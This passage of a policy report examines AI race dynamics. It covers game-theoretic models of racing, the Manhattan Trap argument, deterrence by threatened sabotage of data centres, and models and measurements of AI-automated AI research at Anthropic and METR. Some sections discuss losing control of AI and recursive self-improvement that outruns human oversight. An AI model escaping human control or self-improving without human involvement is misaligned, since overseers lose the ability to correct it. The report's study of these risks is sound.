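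Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, and close races are much more common than races in which every team is weak. When µ and e are both low, the risk is instead higher if teams know only their own capability. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

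In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks and estimates of training compute have since given rivals a fair idea of where they stand. If enmity is high, the model implies that this knowledge has made the race more dangerous. Nobody can measure µ or e, so the model can show what raises or lowers the risk but not how large it is.

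### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, change one assumption. In the older model the highest score always wins, although real research also involves luck. They consider two states whose performance, k, is capability minus safety, and give the first state this chance of winning:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

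The parameter m is the race's *decisiveness*. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of victory when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up a precaution does more to raise the chance of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that learn each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and relax, or find that they are nearly level and start cutting corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when it is below. The 2013 model's conclusion that public information is dangerous therefore applies to highly decisive races, but not to those where luck matters more. It is unclear how decisive AI development is. Scaling laws make progress fairly predictable, which suggests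 a high m, but xAI's poor return on Grok 4's enormous training budget suggests a lower one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were spending heavily and working in secret. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which alone could explain the haste.

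They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, as it could with AI. These races are more dangerous because each state's precautions protect both, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the other.

Dafoe asked in 2018 whether races are always most dangerous when the leader's margin is small. The answer seems to depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can raise the risk, because the lagging state has more reason to gamble.

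### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

In October 2026 the game theorist Vincent Conitzer attended an AI safety meeting where some participants described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Conitzer tests the description in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start the process. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players.

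If the damage adds up when both start, each player gets 1 − 2r. When r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who starts alone gets 1/4 and the other gets −3/4. Both get −1/2 if both start and 0 if neither does. But the damage may not add up. If self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger, and each player gets 1 − r when both start.

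Conitzer works through particular values of r. The thresholds in this table follow from his payoffs.

| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start, or neither does (Stag Hunt) |

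A *Stag Hunt* has two stable outcomes, one of which is better for everyone, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Conitzer thinks the bottom right cell is closest to the common argument that we may as well go ahead and have the benefits, because the other side will do it anyway. The argument is valid there if the other side really will start, but mutual restraint is equally stable and both players prefer it.

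Conitzer compares the situation to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without, yet it would be odd for two sensible people to end up both lighting them. His best explanation is that they have always lit small candles out of habit, and now the shop sells only very large ones. He concedes that real developers have no single button to press, and he doubts that anyone understands self-improvement well enough to choose a value for r.

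Conitzer's players are equally careful and equally dangerous. This reference's own example drops that assumption. Suppose that going first carries a 40% chance of disaster, perhaps because the state would have to rush, while letting the rival go first carries a 20% chance. The state values its own safe victory at 1 and disaster at 0. If it values a safe rival victory at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and going first is worth 0.60, so it should wait. If it values a safe rival victory at only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.40 and it should go first. The two options are equal when it values a safe rival victory at 0.75. Two advisers who agree on every probability can therefore give opposite advice if one puts that value above 0.75 and the other puts it below.

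### Keeping a lead to buy time

Some strategists accept that there is a race and want a responsible country to get far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. The 2013 model partly supports this strategy. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so a bigger lead makes it more cautious. Dafoe similarly reasons that if close races are the most dangerous, leaders should keep their capabilities from spreading.

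Measures that widen a lead can also increase enmity. Suppose that export controls raise the lead, Δ, from 0.3 to 0.4, but the resentment they cause raises enmity, e, from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and controls might do less diplomatic harm than that. But a government that counts only the months it gains overlooks the effect of enmity on safety.

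The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety work. Plausible leads last roughly 5 to 18 months by the estimates given earlier, and a government that doesn't know how close its rival is will be reluctant to give up any of that time.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period before human-level AI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that rivalry is already making companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but states that race hard have strong reasons for secrecy. Without openness, a faster race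 leaves states less time to correct a wrong guess about their rivals.

### A state-led project and the Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons against it. They grant the race's supporters the assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this.

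The first danger Katzke and Futerman derive is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, then China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might expect to win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, since leaks help rivals keep up, and preventing leaks gives them more reason to attack.

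They also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a leap in capability too fast for rivals to follow, which leaves the least time to develop ways to control the AI. The third danger is that a technology able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same power at home. This danger may not deter a government, because the people who decide whether to race might expect to hold that power themselves.

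Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state could still choose to race. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, it will race. They argue that once states count all three dangers, both would prefer that neither race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a *trust dilemma*, which is another name for Conitzer's Stag Hunt.

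In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read to match that definition, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is very low, but it depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 86%. Supporters of a race think that outcome would be catastrophic, and Katzke and Futerman's own assumption of a decisive military advantage gives them good reason to think so. Cooperation is possible in a trust dilemma, but it could require more trust than the states can achieve.

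James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a very advanced AI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one strike or defend perfectly against it. Nobody can rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, states have much less reason to race or to attack a rival that is racing. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government might still attack because it feared a capability its rival could never have built.

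### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI should refrain from making one. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

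The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Unlike that proposal, MAIM can start without a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most important red line is AI research that runs with no human involvement. Under their proposal, states would announce a ladder of responses, from mild interference to severe sabotage, and keep discussing what would trigger each step. They would also avoid drastic efforts to harden their own projects, since a rival might take these as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily and because security at most AI companies is lax. Iran's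 drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 support their view that data centres are physically exposed.

Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. A state that obeys gives up its project, and one that disobeys and is sabotaged loses it too, so it might as well try. To illustrate with another of this reference's own calculations, suppose that dominance is worth 10 to a state, that sabotage stops the project with probability p, and that being stopped leaves the state worse off by 1 than obeying would have. The state will race unless p is above about 91%. If the extra loss is 10, the threshold falls to 50%. If there is no extra loss, only certain sabotage will deter the state.

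Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but in making it they give up much of the claim that the threat deters racing. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

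Red lines are another weak point. According to *Refining MAIM*, the scheme assumes that outsiders can see when AI progress reaches a certain level and stop it before AI overtakes humans. David Abecassis, one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, fears that a self-improving system could get from the red line to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years (see the next section). They also argue that vague red lines can work, since no rival has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that took down its power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, and the crossing of an AI red line may not be. Conitzer's working group at the October meeting struggled to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. If AI does nearly all the research and people approve each step, governments could disagree about whether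 this is assisted research or grounds for an attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question the premise that a single state could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that no state can base its security on the hope that it won't.

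Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high in a world of threatened sabotage, as they do for an American national project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even without a doctrine such as MAIM. They are partly right. Announced limits and regular talks would be safer than unannounced attacks. But under MAIM, governments would also treat sabotage as legitimate self-defence, which makes it easier for them to attack early and on poor intelligence.

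Two later proposals try to avoid relying on the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival reaching AGI first. A country has less reason to rush if it can survive losing the race. But MAIM treats protection against attack as a possible provocation, so a government can't fully adopt both MAIM and the rideout strategy.

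### Race talk and what China wants

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can persuade governments that they have no time for caution or consultation, and can start the race it describes. Talk can start a race if the states are in a Stag Hunt, where each side races only if it expects the other to. A speech that convinces a rival you are racing can then be enough to make it race too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, talk makes no difference, because each side races whatever it expects from the other.

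Talk of winning an AI race is common. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and is going to win it. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes that countries are also running a marathon to accumulate the benefits of AI, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, and that good risk management helps a country win it.

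During the Cold War, talk fed a real arms race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States built more than a thousand by 1965, well after it had learned of its mistake, so false beliefs can't have been the only cause of the race.

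Whether China is racing towards superintelligence matters to every strategy in this section, but there is little public evidence. Most of it suggests that the government has other priorities. The congressional testimony cited earlier describes policymakers who care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching human-level AI. The government has also left Nvidia chips in Hong Kong warehouses, which would be strange if it were racing. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said openly that his company is pursuing human-level AI, and Beijing wants a vast expansion of computing capacity by 2030. Hendrycks and Khoja think Americans should assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic stakes as well as American ones do. That assumption is prudent, but Chinese analysts could understand the stakes without the government having decided to race.

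It seems most likely that some Chinese companies are aiming for the same goal as OpenAI and Anthropic, but that their government has not yet committed the country's resources to it. An American crash programme could change that by giving Beijing an obvious reason to race. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it had he known Germany would fail to build one. American officials today have better ways to check whether a rival is racing, because a Chinese sprint would need far more computing power than China can now produce. An early sign would probably be Beijing allowing imports of the chips it now blocks.

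## How AI that automates AI research could change the balance

The leads of 5 to 18 months calculated earlier are based on algorithms continuing to improve at roughly their recent pace. If AI systems take over the research behind those improvements, progress could speed up enough to change how much of an advantage a lead gives.

In AI-assisted research, people do the work and hand parts of it, such as writing code, to AI tools. In automated AI research, AI systems do a large share of the work while people choose the problems and judge the results. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over those decisions too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for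 a process that needs no humans.

None of these labels implies a particular rate of progress. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that this doesn't follow, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Progress could slow to a stop even if research were fully automated, or keep accelerating while people still direct the research.

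### A model of the feedback

A simple model has one equation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of A = k × A^γ

The constant k sets the initial pace and depends on how much compute and how many people a developer has. The exponent γ combines two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up discovery, but researchers find the easy ideas first, which slows it down. If the first effect is stronger, γ is positive and growth accelerates, while if the second is stronger, γ is negative and growth slows.

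Each doubling of A takes 2^(−γ) times as long as the one before. In this reference's own example, the first doubling takes six months:

| γ | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.1 | 11.2 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. With γ at 0.1, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that efficiency would become infinite after about 90 months. That is impossible, so γ must fall at some point, but nobody knows when. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call growth that accelerates this way hyperbolic in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Dafoe co-wrote. They expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape well before efficiency becomes infinite.

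The length of the first doubling matters as much as the sign of γ. If automation cut it to one month, ten doublings would take 7.5 months with γ at 0.1 and 14 months with γ at −0.1. A government would find either pace alarming, although successive doublings get faster only in the first case.

This bears on David Abecassis's fear that AI could pass from a red line to superintelligence within days or weeks. For ten doublings to fit into two weeks with γ at 0.1, the first would have to take about two days. Training a new frontier model takes much longer. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) shows why this delay matters, using the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If the number is 1.5, a small gain in research ability leads to a gain one and a half times as large in the next generation of models. The gain can't grow faster than that per generation,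 however hard the researchers work, so the time needed to build each generation limits the speed of the whole process. Developers could shorten that time, or improve a model without retraining it, but they would have to do so drastically for superintelligence to arrive within weeks.

### Do gains in labour outrun harder ideas?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every research task and the stock of chips stayed fixed. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, the compute needed to run an image recognition system of a given standard fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort across several such fields. In their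 model, this means the first systems able to fully automate the research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

Their estimate probably overstates the contribution of research labour. They measure effort by counting people, but those people also had more compute for experiments every year, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers must have come from the extra compute.

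*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes compute, and asks whether today's mixture of people and AI is already enough. In its main calculation, γ is positive when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability

The paper sets the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. It sets the third at 6.5, so each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

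The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises staff output by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between those two models, Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold gain in output, which is equivalent to 16 successive gains of about 9%. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high and finds that even a gain of that size is too low to sustain an acceleration, though it expects each further point to have a larger effect.

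That reassuring result depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, which comes from data up to 2023. Putting Anson Ho's more recent guess of tenfold annual growth into the same formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. At the bottom of Ho's range, where efficiency doubles each year, the threshold rises to 24%. These recalculations were made for this report and keep the paper's older growth rate for research inputs, which may be too low for recent years. They still show that the public data aren't enough to establish whether γ is above or below zero.

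An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute a training run needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles and then stops improving. The same paper predicts such spurts because AI is better at work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster, than at inventing new model designs.

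### Whether compute limits the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If AI made research labour almost free while the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress.

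This reference's own example gives labour and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed. The entries show how much total research effort increases.

| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100 times as much | 30× | 10× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheap compute by buying far more of it per employee, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

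Their two versions of the calculation give very different values of σ. The first treats raw compute as the input and gives σ = 2.58. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use staff instead. This version gives σ = −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

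With the first result, a positive γ is plausible. With the second, γ is positive only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely. They don't choose between the two, and they have only 27 yearly observations. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimates would be unaffected if the true ratio were different but constant, but if it changed over time, both could be badly wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption in effect fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. Denain and Wu later found that OpenAI spent far more on experiments and other research computing than on final training runs, which casts doubt on the assumption.

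The dispute is over whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform. If they don't, developers need more research compute each time frontier models grow, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) infers from the limited data that software alone could not then produce an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains appear only at scale supports this view. On the other side, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that more skilful researchers waste fewer experiments.

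A hundred researchers working at once don't make discoveries a hundred times as fast as one, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the number of researchers, they make discoveries only ten times as fast. A developer with a million copies of an AI researcher might therefore gain less than a developer with fewer copies that think faster.

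### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed company figures. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

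Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding would at best halve the length of a project. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

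Another Anthropic test measured judgement, which matters more for full automation. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's answer was rated better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This is good evidence that the models improved, but because the company had selected moments when the researcher chose badly, it is little evidence that Claude's judgement equals a researcher's. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' answers were rated better only about 20% of the time.

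Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. This is automated research as this report uses the term, but it is still some way from recursive self-improvement.

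Sceptics have good reason to distrust the staff poll. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

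A controlled experiment would be better, but has become hard to run. An influential METR trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the work, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained least from it. METR thinks the tools speed developers up more now than in early 2025, but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much.

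Rising spending is harder to dismiss as a survey error. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently expects value from that money, though companies sometimes overspend on new tools.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

The strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

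METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

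In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of researchers. Progress comes from both more compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute contribute equally to finding algorithms, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas have also become harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

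Her squaring step assumes σ = 1. If compute were a tighter constraint, a tenfold gain in labour would not be enough. In the table above, with σ at 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. If METR's findings are right, they are therefore some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck so far.

They are much weaker evidence that the acceleration will feed on itself. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. But a single increase in speed is consistent with either a negative or a positive γ. Burtsev shows that a company can move fast without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anybody notices a change in speed. To distinguish self-amplification from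 speed alone, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next, over several generations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but bottlenecks may become obvious only after progress reaches them.

The benchmark also covers mainly tasks with clear answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the economy needs. Narrow abilities could accelerate sharply while broad ones improve at their old pace. A state might then quickly get better at hacking or mathematics but barely improve at logistics or persuasion.

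### Whether a small lead widens

Suppose two states have equal compute and follow the same feedback equation, but one is six months behind and neither learns from the other. The follower stays six months behind because it repeats the leader's history exactly, but the amount of progress made in those six months changes. This table continues this report's own example, in which the first doubling takes six months.

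| γ | Leader's advantage in efficiency at first | After the leader's tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | More than 100× |
| 0.1 | 2× | 3.5× |
| 0 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.1 | 2× | 1.4× |

At 4.5 index points per doubling, a 3.5× advantage adds about eight points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That would be useful in a cyber conflict, but nobody thinks a country with GPT-5.5 could use it to subdue one with GPT-5. If γ were 0.5, the gap would be about 30 points, and Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage would look far more realistic. A supporter of that idea therefore has to show that γ is large and stays large for many doublings, not just that it is positive.

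In practice, followers do learn from leaders, which narrows the gap but can also speed up everyone. In Burtsev's model, a group of developers can be self-amplifying even if no single member is. Suppose two countries each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gain in one adds a gain of 0.4 in the other. Each would slow down on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1 and accelerate. A government that blocks the exchange of methods to protect its lead might also slow everyone's progress, including its own.

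So far there are only faint signs that a leading developer is extending its lead. METR finds that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 across all developers and 1.9 at Anthropic. The difference might mean that Anthropic is gaining on its rivals. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

### Why compute may matter more

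While people do the research, a country can partly make up for scarce chips with talented staff, as DeepSeek has done. This becomes harder when AI does the research, because AI researchers also run on chips. Suppose two countries have equally good algorithms and the same number of human researchers, but one has seven times the compute, about the American advantage over China. If people do all the research and σ is 1 with equal weights, the country with more compute has 2.6 times the research effort. Once AI does all the research, that country has seven times the effort, because it can run seven times as many AI researchers and experiments.

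If speed rose in proportion to effort and γ were zero, the richer country would complete ten doublings before the poorer one completed two. That is an upper limit, because duplicated work and copying would both reduce the advantage, and American compute is split among rival companies that use much of it to serve customers. Automation still makes a lead in chips more valuable and a lead in human talent less valuable, which strengthens the case for export controls if they can hold until automation arrives. The Gulf monarchies could also, in effect, buy the research workforce they lack, as long as the United States let them have the chips and a good enough model to run on them.

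Eth and Davidson's argument that a software explosion needs no new chips is compatible with the previous claim, although the two seem to conflict. A country with a modest stock of compute might be able to start the process, and a country with more would still go through it faster. This difference in speed matters most to a government trying to keep pace. A government trying to stop every dangerous project would be more concerned that a modest stock might be enough, because it would then have to monitor smaller clusters as well as the largest.

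### What governments can't see

Satellite images can't show when a developer improves the software running on its existing chips. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make regulations based on amounts of compute out of date for the leading developers. They want monitoring to cover companies' internal research and the models they use privately, since a company could automate its research with a model it never releases.

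Anthropic's reports show how little a government might learn from public documents. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

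Outsiders can't check even METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, particularly if shared methods speed up the whole field, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets.

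Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its AI speeds up research. It sells coding agents and is offering its shares to the public, so it benefits if people believe that its AI doubles the speed of research. It may also want to stay just below a threshold that would oblige it to take further precautions. An outside reviewer who can see the private data corrects for both incentives, but METR did its review at Anthropic's invitation and subject to the company's right to redact.

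Rival governments see even less. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which complicates any attempt to limit the process by agreement. China could count American data centres and still miss a tenfold speed-up in the work of the researchers who use them. It could also believe a company's exaggerated claim of such a speed-up and conclude that it had less time than it did.

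## How AI shifts power between governments, companies and citizens

A government that can't tell what a company's AI can do may try to control the company. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work, ordered it to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its own.

Governments often justify such steps through *securitisation*, which means treating a technology as a matter of national security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security* (1998). On their account, even a dangerous technology becomes a security issue only when a leader presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. The leader can then use secrecy and emergency powers that people would reject in ordinary politics. In 2018 Dafoe asked when this might happen to AI, and which legal tools a state would use to close off private research.

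Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would merge the leading AI laboratories into one state project. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied in 2024 that the government would more likely leave them privately owned and control them by gradually adding legal and commercial pressure, which they called *soft nationalisation*. Their reasons were mostly practical: the companies behind frontier AI are worth trillions of dollars, their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business, and a takeover would end the competition that American politicians credit for the country's lead. A government can also get much of what it wants by inspecting models before release, limiting a company's customers or placing officials inside it.

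Events so far fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. But this forecast was also much harder to get wrong, because almost any intervention short of a takeover would count as soft nationalisation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

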